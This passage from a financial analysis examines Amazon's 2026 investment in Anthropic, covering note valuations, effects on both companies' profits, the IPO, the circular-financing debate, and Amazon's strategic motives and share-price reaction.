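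By September 30, the two methods had produced very different per-share values for nearly the same asset. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon valued its notes at about $79.44 for each Anthropic share they could convert into, but its preferred stock at $56.40 a share. The notes' value reflected expectations for the IPO, while the preferred stock's value was still close to the Series H price of $58.90. At the notes' per-share value, the preferred stock would have been worth about $38 billion more, so the $238.7 billion total was low by Amazon's own estimate of what an Anthropic share was worth.

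In June, before Anthropic's filing became public, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported estimates of $135 billion to $160 billion for Amazon's stake at the Series H valuation, when the notes' conversion terms were still secret. With those terms known, Amazon's full claim of about 3.48 billion shares comes to roughly $205 billion at the Series H price.

### Amazon's profit with and without the gains

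Amazon's operating income excludes these gains, so it is a better guide than net income to how the business is doing. The last column below estimates net income without the gains, assuming they are taxed at 25%, which is close to the rate Amazon recorded on the notes that converted in the first quarter.

| Quarter | Operating income | Gains before tax | Net income | Net income without the gains |
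|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17.4 billion | $9.5 billion | $21.2 billion | About $14.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $23.9 billion | $16.8 billion | $30.3 billion | About $17.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $27.5 billion | $53.4 billion | $62.6 billion | About $22.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $28.1 billion | Under $0.1 billion | $20.7 billion | About $20.7 billion |

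Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of "other income" for the second quarter and attributed it primarily to Anthropic. Because that figure covers all other income, not only the Anthropic gains, the estimate for that quarter is slightly too low. Over the first nine months of 2026, the gains account for about 46% of Amazon's net income of $113.6 billion.

Amazon's headline profit can be misleading, as it was in the third quarter of 2026. Net income fell 2.4% from a year earlier, which Amazon attributed mainly to the $9.5 billion Anthropic gain in the 2025 figure, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Operating income rose 61%, and net income would have risen by almost half without the gains.

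The gains brought Amazon no cash. Its cash flow statement for the second quarter starts with net income of $62.6 billion, subtracts $53.4 billion of non-operating income, and adds back depreciation and other items to reach $45.4 billion of cash from operations. Amazon also recorded tax on the gains as an expense, but it generally won't owe that tax until it sells the shares. Over the twelve months to June, Amazon reported net income of $135.3 billion and a free cash outflow of $7.6 billion. Spending on data centers explains much of that difference, but the Anthropic gains widened it considerably.

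### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs, according to EconoTimes. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives an investor shares later in return for cash now. Anthropic's operations lost about $0.7 billion, and the remaining $7.6 billion came from other items.

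Suppose Amazon holds a $1 million note that converts into about 198,000 shares at $5.05 each. Those shares are worth $11.7 million at the Series H price of $58.90 and $16.4 million at $83. Anthropic has to record the $4.8 million difference as a loss, although it has paid nothing and still owes Amazon the same number of shares. When the note converts, Anthropic issues the shares and the liability disappears, again without any payment.

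The loss reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other stockholders. Amazon will receive shares at $2.09 or $5.05 that Anthropic could now sell for far more, and the other stockholders will own a smaller part of the company. Anthropic accepted that cost when it took the money, when few people would have predicted these share prices. The 2026 losses measure how good the deal has since become for Amazon and don't affect whether Anthropic can pay its AWS bill this year.

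Anthropic's net loss reached $104 billion for the first nine months, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors attributes $94.3 billion of charges in that period to the notes. Stan describes much of the loss as a "one-off charge", which is too generous because Anthropic revalues the notes every quarter and most of them are still outstanding.

### Why the companies valued the same notes $15.7 billion apart

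Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on September 30, but Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, which spotted the gap, points out that Amazon held every Anthropic note then outstanding, so both companies were valuing the same contracts on the same day. Anthropic's figure works out to about $70.91 a share, compared with Amazon's $79.44.

Cape Fear Advisors points out that the holder and issuer value the notes from different positions, and that a company valuing its own debt has to allow for the risk that it won't pay. Some gap is normal, but credit risk can hardly explain a gap of $15.7 billion, because the notes' principal was only $6.2 billion and Anthropic can meet the rest of the claim by issuing shares, which takes no cash.

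Different assumptions about the IPO are a more likely cause. Each company had to estimate the offering price, the date and the chance that the offering would fail, and decide how much to deduct because the notes were hard to sell. If they agreed on everything else, Anthropic would have needed to deduct only about 11% more than Amazon to produce the whole gap. Anthropic was a private company whose value had more than doubled since February, so a disagreement of that size would be modest.

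Anthropic had some reason to prefer a low estimate, since using Amazon's would have made its loss $15.7 billion larger. Amazon had less reason to prefer a high one, because gains on the notes do not count toward its profit. There is no evidence that either company chose its estimate to make its results look better, and investors who understood the charge would probably have ignored it. Cape Fear Advisors considers the size of the gap between the estimates unexplained.

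Amazon's estimate was closer to the notes' value at the IPO price of $83 a share. At that price, the notes were worth $152.8 billion, $6.6 billion more than Amazon's figure and $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's. The offering came seven weeks after September 30, and demand for the shares may have grown by then, so the IPO price doesn't prove that Amazon's estimate was right on that date.

### The outcome of the share offering

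Anthropic set the $83 price on November 18, above the $70 to $78 range in its November filing. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The shares rose as much as 34% before closing just above $97, up 17%, Stan reported.

News reports valued Anthropic on what appear to be two different share counts. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) gave $1.5 trillion at the offering price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave $1.3 trillion, even though the share price was higher by then. The lower valuation matches the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, while the higher one matches Cape Fear Advisors' count of 18.1 billion, which includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Using the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close.

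Amazon received shares for its preferred stock and another 292.8 million shares for the notes that the ownership cap allowed it to convert. Converting the remaining notes would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%.

| | Number of shares | Value at $83 | Value at $97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Amazon holds | 1.936 billion | $161 billion | $188 billion |
| Shares behind the remaining notes | 1.548 billion | $128 billion | $150 billion |
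| Total | 3.484 billion | $289 billion | $338 billion |

The unconverted notes became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Their conversion price is the lowest of about $3.37, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. At prices near today's, the number of shares is fixed. If the market price fell below $3.37, Amazon would get more shares for the same notes, but those shares would be worth very little.

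Amazon could add to this holding if Anthropic draws the remaining $15 billion of funding. Amazon's first-quarter report gives more detail on those terms than the April announcements did. The milestones are based on how much capacity Amazon has delivered rather than how much Anthropic has ordered. The arrangement expires 30 months after the IPO, in about May 2029. Amazon also had an option to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's funding rounds and deduct it from the total. It almost certainly used that option for its Series H purchase. If so, none of the conditional money invested so far depended on a milestone.

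### What the offering does to future results

Amazon is likely to report another very large gain for the fourth quarter. At $83 a share, its former preferred stock in Anthropic is worth about $136 billion, or $44 billion more than Amazon's September figure. The converted notes became shares worth about $24 billion, nearly all of it gain that now moves into profit. Together these would add about $67 billion before tax, roughly twice the $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion of operating income that Amazon expects for the quarter. The actual gain will probably depend on Anthropic's share price on December 31.

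After that, Amazon's profit will probably move with Anthropic's stock. Amazon's Class N shares do not trade, but they can now be valued using the market price of the public Class A shares. Liverance calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion. A $20 fall would reduce Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $39 billion, more than its operating income in any quarter so far this year. Until now, long gaps between funding rounds have protected Amazon's profit from such swings.

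Anthropic will have the opposite problem for as long as the rollover notes remain, because it will record a loss when its share price rises and a paper profit when it falls. Raising the value of all the notes from its September estimate to the $83 offering price would add another $22.3 billion loss. If the shares then end the year at $97, the unconverted notes would add about $21.7 billion more, bringing the quarterly loss to about $44 billion before any operating income or expenses. Amazon could end these swings by waiving the cap and converting the notes. At current prices, that would also move more than $100 billion of gains into Amazon's own profit.

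## The dispute over circular financing

Critics describe the deal as circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money with the supplier. Amazon buys Anthropic's stock, Anthropic pays AWS for computing, and AWS reports the payments as revenue. Growth at AWS supports Amazon's share price, and the extra computing helps Anthropic grow, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Amazon links tighten* described both benefits to Amazon without objecting to them.

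Critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that AWS's revenue from Anthropic is not real because Amazon supplied the money. The second is that such deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. The third is that the risk is concentrated, because Amazon would lose both a customer and an investment if Anthropic failed.

### Following $5 billion around the loop

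The example below assumes that AWS spends $4 billion to provide $5 billion of computing. That is roughly the ratio of SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of owning and running Trainium3 capacity to the reported price of Anthropic's Google capacity. Amazon's actual margin on the contract is not public. The last two steps use the proportions in Anthropic's third-quarter results and treat all its costs as cash.

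| Step | Amazon's cash | Anthropic's cash | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys stock | −$5 billion | +$5 billion | No revenue or profit for either company |
| Anthropic buys computing from AWS | +$5 billion | −$5 billion | $5 billion of revenue for AWS and $5 billion of expense for Anthropic |
| AWS pays for chips, buildings and electricity | −$4 billion | None | $4 billion of costs and $1 billion of profit for AWS |
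| Customers pay for Claude | None | +$8.6 billion | $8.6 billion of revenue for Anthropic |
| Anthropic pays its other costs | None | −$3.9 billion | $3.9 billion of expense for Anthropic |
| Total | −$4 billion | +$4.7 billion | $1 billion profit for Amazon and $0.3 billion loss for Anthropic |

After the first three steps, Amazon reports a profit of $1 billion although it has $4 billion less cash than it started with. It also owns $5 billion of stock in a company that has just lost $5 billion. If no customer ever paid for Claude, the stock would become worthless and Amazon would have to write it off, turning its $1 billion profit into a $4 billion loss, the amount it spent providing the computing. Circular financing can therefore make a supplier look profitable until it has to write off its investment.

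Customers' payments leave Anthropic with $4.7 billion after its other costs. This is nearly as much as Amazon invested, and it lets Anthropic buy almost all of its next $5 billion of computing without new money from Amazon.

Amazon's cash falls earlier than the table suggests, because it pays for chips and buildings before Anthropic uses them and spreads the expense over several years in its accounts.

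### How much of the bill Amazon's money could pay

Amazon's maximum investment of $25 billion is about 23% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend. At least $85 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or lenders. The $10 billion that Amazon had paid by June is 9% of the required spending.

Amazon's money matters more in the early years. Anthropic's minimum AWS spending averages $11 billion a year, so $25 billion would cover about 27 months. But Amazon's promise of further funding expires in about May 2029, and Anthropic must keep paying AWS for seven years after that.

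Amazon's deal with OpenAI two months earlier was more circular by this measure. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI in an agreement that included a cloud commitment of about $100 billion, which makes the investment about half the size of OpenAI's commitment.

### What the critics and defenders argue

The economist Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, makes the fullest case against Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. He objects that much of the money Anthropic spends with the two companies came from them or from investors their investments attracted, though he sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising customer. He also argues that gains on Anthropic's stock make Amazon look more profitable than it is. Amazon's shares trade at about 21 times its reported earnings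 but, by his calculation, nearly 40 times its profit from operations.

Baker's argument is stronger if it covers all of Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon, Google and the suppliers that bought stock alongside the IPO put at least $46 billion into Anthropic in 2026, more than Anthropic's revenue of $33.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. No one can measure how many other investors invested because Amazon and Google had, but the effect was probably large in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had little revenue.

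Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, raised a related concern before the 2026 deal. They studied confidential documents about Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's with Microsoft. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), they wrote that the partnerships required AI developers to spend "a large portion" of the investment on the investor's cloud. They called this "circular spending" and suggested that cloud companies might use it to limit their possible losses. The report combined the three partnerships' terms to protect confidential information, so it does not show how much of Amazon's early investment Anthropic had to spend on Amazon's cloud.

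That protection is smaller than it seems. In the traced example, Amazon gets all $5 billion back as revenue but still loses $4 billion if Anthropic fails, because it has to pay for the computing. It would lose much less if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but that was not the case at AWS in 2026. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS's capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of 2027.

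dcahn's *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* argues that chip companies that invest in their customers are in effect cutting their prices to stimulate demand. Amazon's April stock purchase does not fit that description well, because Amazon, the supplier, got the bargain. It bought at a $380 billion valuation when other investors were reportedly offering $800 billion. Amazon may still have given Anthropic a discount on computing. The FTC staff found discounted computing among the terms of the partnerships they studied, but the prices in the 2026 contract are secret.

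Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended circular deals. In December 2025 he acknowledged that Anthropic had made some, though "not at the same scale as some other players," according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He argued that they solve a timing problem. Arpu's *The Logic of the AI Stack* sets out his arithmetic: a gigawatt of AI computing needs about $50 billion at the start, or $10 billion a year over a useful life of five years. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was then about $9 billion, so it could not have paid $50 billion in advance but could hope to afford $10 billion a year soon. A supplier with plenty of capital can bridge that gap and recover its money as the customer grows.

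This argument is good as long as the customer grows. Amodei acknowledged this condition, warning that some companies were "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks, by committing to too much.

Jassy's defense is that demand exceeds supply. On Amazon's October earnings call, he said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up," as D'Innocenzio reported. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he also expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But Anthropic is one of those customers, so strong demand alone does not answer critics who ask where the customers get their money.

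### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent new telecom companies money to buy more equipment, as Built In recounts in its explanation of circular financing. Many of the borrowers had few customers. When investors stopped funding them in 2000 and 2001, they could not repay the loans or order more equipment, so the suppliers lost loans and sales at the same time.

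According to commonly cited figures, the American company Lucent had about $8.1 billion in customer financing commitments and Canada's Nortel had $3.1 billion, or about 24% and 10% of their respective revenues in 2000. Lucent then lost $16.2 billion in its 2001 fiscal year, and Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001. Only part of those losses came from bad loans. Much of the rest came from restructuring and from write-downs of businesses the companies had bought at high prices.

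Amazon's $25 billion is about 14% of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion. Adding the $50 billion for OpenAI brings the total to 41%, a larger share than Lucent's. Amazon as a whole can bear this far more easily because it also has a huge retail business. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the twelve months to September, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a company that sold wireless internet connections to offices, show how supplier finance can create false demand. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and in 2009 a US appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million to Winstar's bankruptcy estate. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, often at the end of a quarter, so that Lucent could report more revenue.

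Anthropic's position in 2026 was almost the opposite of Winstar's. Anthropic had too little computing capacity, limited its customers' use, and paid other suppliers a premium for more. It also had far more revenue than Winstar. Anthropic used new capacity as soon as it arrived, whereas most of the fiber-optic cable that companies laid during the telecom boom went unused for years.

The financing also differs in form. Winstar had to repay Lucent's loans, and missing a payment could bankrupt it. In 2026 Amazon bought stock, which Anthropic never has to repay. Amazon's older notes are loans, but their principal was only $6.2 billion at the end of September, and Amazon would much rather have the shares than be repaid.

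In other ways the comparison is uncomfortable for Amazon. Telecom companies also built long before they knew what customers would pay for, and strong early growth made that look safe. Fiber stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy it cheaply and profit, but AI chips lose much of their value within about five years. If demand fell for several years, much of Amazon's investment in Trainium would be obsolete before demand recovered.

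Supplier finance can also disappear when the customer is counting on it. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. BlockEden.xyz's *The Great AI Circular Financing Loop* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that an investment of that size was "not in the cards." Anthropic has firmer rights under Amazon's contract than a letter of intent would give it, but it can draw the remaining $15 billion only as Amazon delivers capacity.

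### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic resembles the telecom loans more closely than Amazon's does. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, from Anthropic in place of rent for TPU chips. Rijo reported that under the contract, Anthropic can never take the money as cash.

Amazon, by contrast, pays cash for its stock, and no published term requires Anthropic to spend that cash at AWS. Anthropic could in principle use it to pay Google or its own employees, though it would still owe AWS the minimum.

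The notes could cover about a third of a five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

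Anthropic said it did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO, and it has so much cash that it may never need to. The notes would be most useful if its revenue fell short, but Anthropic may not be able to rely on the contract then. It warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make much of the lease payable immediately while restricting its use of the $42 billion. It also warned that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest."

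Broadcom also supports outside lenders. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion financing to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value for the lenders with the first claim on the equipment.

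Epoch AI describes how such a guarantee works in a similar financing, which has $30 billion of senior debt, repaid first, and $4.5 billion of junior debt. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. If the sale did not raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom would pay the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Broadcom could therefore lose money on chips it had already sold and been paid for. The public terms of Amazon's deal include no such guarantee to Anthropic's lenders.

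### Whether the revenue is real

AWS's revenue from Anthropic is real in the ordinary accounting sense because AWS provided computing that Anthropic used to train Claude and serve customers. To keep suppliers from buying their own sales, US accounting rules require a supplier that pays a customer to subtract the payment from its revenue unless it receives something of equal value in return. Amazon received Anthropic stock, which other investors were willing to buy at the same price or a much higher one.

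Anthropic could also have paid for its 2026 computing without Amazon. In the first nine months, it had revenue of $33.3 billion and compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.9 billion. After all other operating expenses, its operating loss was $1.3 billion, much less than the $10 billion it received from Amazon. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz. Most of the money it had raised from investors was still in the bank.

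Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own suppliers. Zinner notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. The amounts are not public, so we know only that independent customers provide less than 100% of the revenue. Sales through cloud marketplaces differ from these purchases because the cloud company collects the payment but another business provides the money.

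The accusation fits 2025 much better. In the first half of that year, Anthropic's compute costs exceeded its revenue by about $1.1 billion, and Amazon's $1.3 billion payment in the second quarter was larger than that gap. Some of the computing came from Google, but Amazon's investment was helping to pay Anthropic's cloud bills. That October, Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article about fears of an AI bust mentioned circular deals. Anthropic's finances have changed so much since then that arguments from 2025 don't automatically apply to 2026.

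### Whether demand is overstated

Anthropic's current demand for computing is real. In the third quarter, it paid other suppliers a premium for short-term capacity, which it would have had no reason to do if it were buying computing merely to please its investor. Customers were also paying prices for Claude that nearly covered Anthropic's operating expenses, so Anthropic was not creating demand by selling far below cost.

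AWS's growth does not depend mainly on Anthropic either. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion over the year to the third quarter. Anthropic spent $4.9 billion on long-term capacity from all its suppliers in that quarter. Even if AWS had received all of it, and nothing from Anthropic a year earlier, that would explain less than two fifths of the increase. The true share must be lower, because Google receives a good part of the money. Other customers are also buying AI from AWS. 鲍 reports that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold in a year.

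The claim is harder to dismiss for future demand. At the end of September, AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned. If that includes nearly all of Anthropic's $110 billion and OpenAI's roughly $100 billion, more than a third of the backlog comes from two companies in which Amazon has invested.

Anthropic depends on its customers to meet its compute commitments, which are about 65 times the future revenue those customers have contracted to pay. An investor who treats AWS's backlog as proof of demand is therefore partly relying on Anthropic's sales forecast. That forecast may prove right, since Anthropic's planning in 2025 was much too cautious, but the backlog is not independent evidence for it.

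Amazon's capacity milestones, each of which releases $5 billion, could also encourage Anthropic to take more computing capacity than it needs, but the incentive seems weak. If the milestones are spread over all 5 gigawatts, the remaining $15 billion is $3 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis's cost estimate implies that a gigawatt of Trainium3 costs about $6.3 billion a year before any profit for Amazon. The new money would therefore pay for less than six months of the extra capacity, and Anthropic would have to give up stock or take on a note in exchange.

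### Whether the risk is concentrated

The concern about concentrated risk is justified. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Amazon's stake would lose value, Anthropic might be unable to meet its minimum payments, and AWS would need to find other customers for its specialized chips. Those customers would be harder to find if demand for AI were weak in general, because they would be cutting back too. Robert Leitao of the investment firm Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough revenue to support it.

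Estimates of Amazon's exposure vary widely by measure. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's average yearly AWS commitment equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. But Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $238.7 billion in September, about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue. Most of that value is unrealized gain. Amazon invested $18 billion in cash, roughly 11% of its operating cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026.

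Besides its stake in Anthropic, Amazon has money at risk in the data centers that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the New Carlisle data center, most of which Anthropic uses, at $39.3 billion, more than twice what Amazon has paid for its stake. Amazon could rent the buildings and chips to others while AWS is short of capacity, but in a slump it might have to accept much lower prices. Amazon could probably survive the complete failure of Anthropic, though its reported profit would fall sharply.

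Some smaller suppliers might not cope if Anthropic failed to pay. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's yearly commitment at 39% of revenue for Broadcom and the internet company Akamai, 63% for SpaceX, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a British data center company. Nscale is building its business around Anthropic, whose payments it will need for years.

Anthropic depends on its investors too. PitchBook warned that a retreat by Amazon or Google would damage both Anthropic's revenue and its ownership structure, because the two companies sell Claude and hold large stakes in Anthropic. Slower growth could also deprive Anthropic of some of Google's funding, part of which depends on revenue targets, while Anthropic would still owe AWS the full minimum. Anthropic's cash would give it several years to adjust to a modest slowdown, but the contracts make a severe one worse for both Anthropic and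 Amazon.

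## What Amazon wanted and how investors reacted

Amazon wanted a large, long-term user for its Trainium chips, faster growth at AWS, a leading AI model to sell and a share in Anthropic's rising value. Investors reacted mildly well at first, and Amazon's shares rose 0.66% the next day while the S&P 500 fell 0.6%. Since then they have grown more worried about the cost of the data centers, because Amazon's free cash flow fell from slightly positive in the year to March 2026 to negative $42.4 billion in the year to September.

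### A user for Amazon's chips

Andy Jassy made the case for Amazon's chips in his annual letter to shareholders on April 9, eleven days before the deal. He put the run rate of the chip business, which covers Trainium, Graviton and a networking chip called Nitro, at more than $20 billion and said it was growing by over 100% a year. Amazon reported that the run rate had passed $25 billion by the end of June.

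Amazon earned this money by renting out the chips through AWS, so it counts as AWS revenue. Jassy also estimated that a separate company selling the same chips would have a run rate of about $50 billion, but AWS would be its main buyer.

The savings matter more to Amazon than the chip revenue. Jassy expects Trainium, at scale, to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" and to add several hundred basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the operating margin on inference. If the advantage were 400 basis points, AWS would earn $400 million more on every $10 billion of inference revenue than it would with another company's chips. Designing a chip costs about the same whether Amazon makes one million or five million, so a customer as large as Anthropic lowers the cost per chip.

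Amazon already had plenty of buyers for its Trainium chips in April. Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out, that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and that customers had reserved much of Trainium4 about 18 months before it would be widely available. Anthropic added a ten-year commitment, which makes it safer for Amazon to start designing later generations and to order scarce memory in advance. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the deal also reinforced confidence in Trainium, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's AI infrastructure push with Anthropic lifts outlook, but profitability debate grows*.

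### Growth for AWS

AWS was already turning business away, so another customer alone would not have made it grow faster. Jassy wrote that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it and still had "unserved demand". Amazon had to build more capacity, and a long contract makes building less risky.

In February, Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. Jassy told shareholders in April that Amazon was not spending this money "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity it would pay for. He cited OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion, and Anthropic's commitment then gave him a second example of similar size.

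AI was still a small part of AWS at the time. The run rate for AI revenue was over $15 billion in the first quarter, about 10% of AWS's total, and over $25 billion in the second, about 15%. Jassy expects AI to bring in other business, because customers want to run models near their data and then buy more storage and ordinary computing.

### A model to sell and a stake to protect

Amazon has its own models, but Kachwala noted that it had struggled to generate excitement about them. Claude gave AWS a model that customers already wanted. Bedrock took in more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined. 鲍 reported from the October earnings call that Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's basic service for renting servers.

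Amazon's stake in Anthropic has been worth far more than any likely profit from the cloud contract. AWS's operating margin was about 39% in the third quarter, which is probably too high for computing sold in bulk. Even at that margin, Anthropic's minimum spending, which averages $11 billion a year, would bring Amazon $4.3 billion in annual operating profit. By the end of September, the stake was worth more than 50 times that annual profit.

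Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion at the end of March. Most of that value came from notes bought before 2026, which Amazon would have held without the April deal. But Anthropic was running short of computing power, and the deal helped protect the notes' value by adding capacity. If the new capacity made Anthropic worth even 10% more, Amazon would gain about $7 billion, more than a year's profit from the contract.

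### The agreement with OpenAI

Amazon had made a similar deal with OpenAI on February 27. GeekWire called it "the same playbook". In the table, OpenAI's main terms come from Amazon's announcement, the valuation from GeekWire, and the deadline from EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $15 billion, then $35 billion on conditions | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion on conditions |
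| Conditions | Amazon did not name them in its announcement | Delivery of computing capacity, except for up to $5 billion that Amazon could put into funding rounds |
| Deadline for the conditional money | December 31, 2028 | About May 2029 |
| Company's valuation before new money | $730 billion | $350 billion |
| Cloud commitment | $100 billion over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion agreement | At least $110 billion over ten years |
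| Chips | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later chips |
| Exclusivity | AWS is the only outside cloud company that may sell OpenAI's Frontier | None. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude |

Frontier is OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of AI agents. AWS's exclusive right covers only that platform, not OpenAI's models in general. OpenAI also agreed to develop custom models for Amazon's products.

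OpenAI's terms also suggest that Anthropic's minimum covers only part of the 5 gigawatts. OpenAI will pay $100 billion over eight years for about 2 gigawatts, or $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, $110 billion would pay for about 1.8 gigawatts over ten years. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's $100 billion may cover other services and its capacity will arrive in stages.

### Why Amazon backs two rivals

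In an interview about the February deal that Amazon quoted, Jassy predicted that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners" and that the investment would bring a good return. Both predictions could come true without OpenAI beating Anthropic. On the October call, he said he expected six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most large companies using several. If he is right, AWS gains more from selling all of them than from helping one to win.

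Backing both Anthropic and OpenAI also protects Amazon against picking the wrong one. Jassy's letter put both companies' run rates near $30 billion in April. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's had reached $80 billion by the end of October, which few people would have predicted when Amazon made its larger investment in OpenAI. Having both also strengthens Amazon's negotiating position, since neither company is its only source of a leading model or its only large Trainium customer.

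Microsoft has made similar investments, which GeekWire put at more than $13 billion in OpenAI and up to $5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft on April 27, and Amazon announced a "major expansion" of its own OpenAI partnership the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

However, the two AI companies will compete for the same chips. Together they could take up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, while AWS added 3.9 gigawatts for all its customers in 2025. Backing both also doesn't protect Amazon if overall demand for AI falls.

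### The share price on April 20 and 21

The companies announced the deal after the stock market closed on Monday, April 20. The closing prices below come from Briefing.com's *Choppy session as earnings ramp up meets ceasefire uncertainty* (2026) and its *Stock Market Update* for the following day. Prices marked "about" are calculated from percentages in news reports.

| Time in New York | Amazon's share price | Change from Monday's close |
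|---|---|---|
| Monday, April 20, close | $248.28 | |
| Monday, 5:50 p.m. | About $253 | +2% |
| Monday, later report of extended trading | About $255 | +2.7% |
| Tuesday, April 21, before the market opened | About $255 | +2.6% |
| Tuesday, early trading | About $253 | +2% |
| Tuesday, close | $249.91 | +0.66% |
| Wednesday, April 22, close | $255.36 | +2.9% |

*Amazon Going Skynet?* (Ashraf, 2026) gives the 5:50 p.m. figure, and *Wall St gains as AI, earnings momentum outweigh Middle East angst* (Business Recorder, 2026) gives the early Tuesday figure.

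Amazon's stock lost most of its early gain on Tuesday, probably because the whole market fell on news that peace talks with Iran were in doubt, not because investors changed their minds about Anthropic. The Dow Jones Industrial Average went from a gain of 400 points to a loss of 293, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/21/2026* (2026), a swing of about 1.4 percentage points. Amazon's gain shrank by about the same amount, from 2% to 0.66%.

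Amazon's shares beat the S&P 500 by about 1.3 percentage points on the day, a gain worth roughly $35 billion across about 10.9 billion shares. That is not a reliable measure of how the market valued the deal, because Amazon's shares can easily move that much for other reasons. They rose another 2.18% on Wednesday, in a rally that lifted Apple by 2.63% and Alphabet by 2.20%, and they had risen more than 5% on April 9, the day of Jassy's letter (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

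A one-day price move also reflects only what surprised investors. Many probably expected Anthropic to buy more from AWS, its main supplier, so the share price would already have included that part of the deal's value. Investors also did not yet know the capacity milestones or the exact minimum. The reaction does show that they did not see the deal as a serious mistake. Briefing.com's *Amazon-Anthropic alliance deepens, strengthening competitive stance vs. Microsoft and Google* (2026) reported that the promised revenue encouraged investors, but raised questions about when the heavy spending would pay off.

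### What analysts expected

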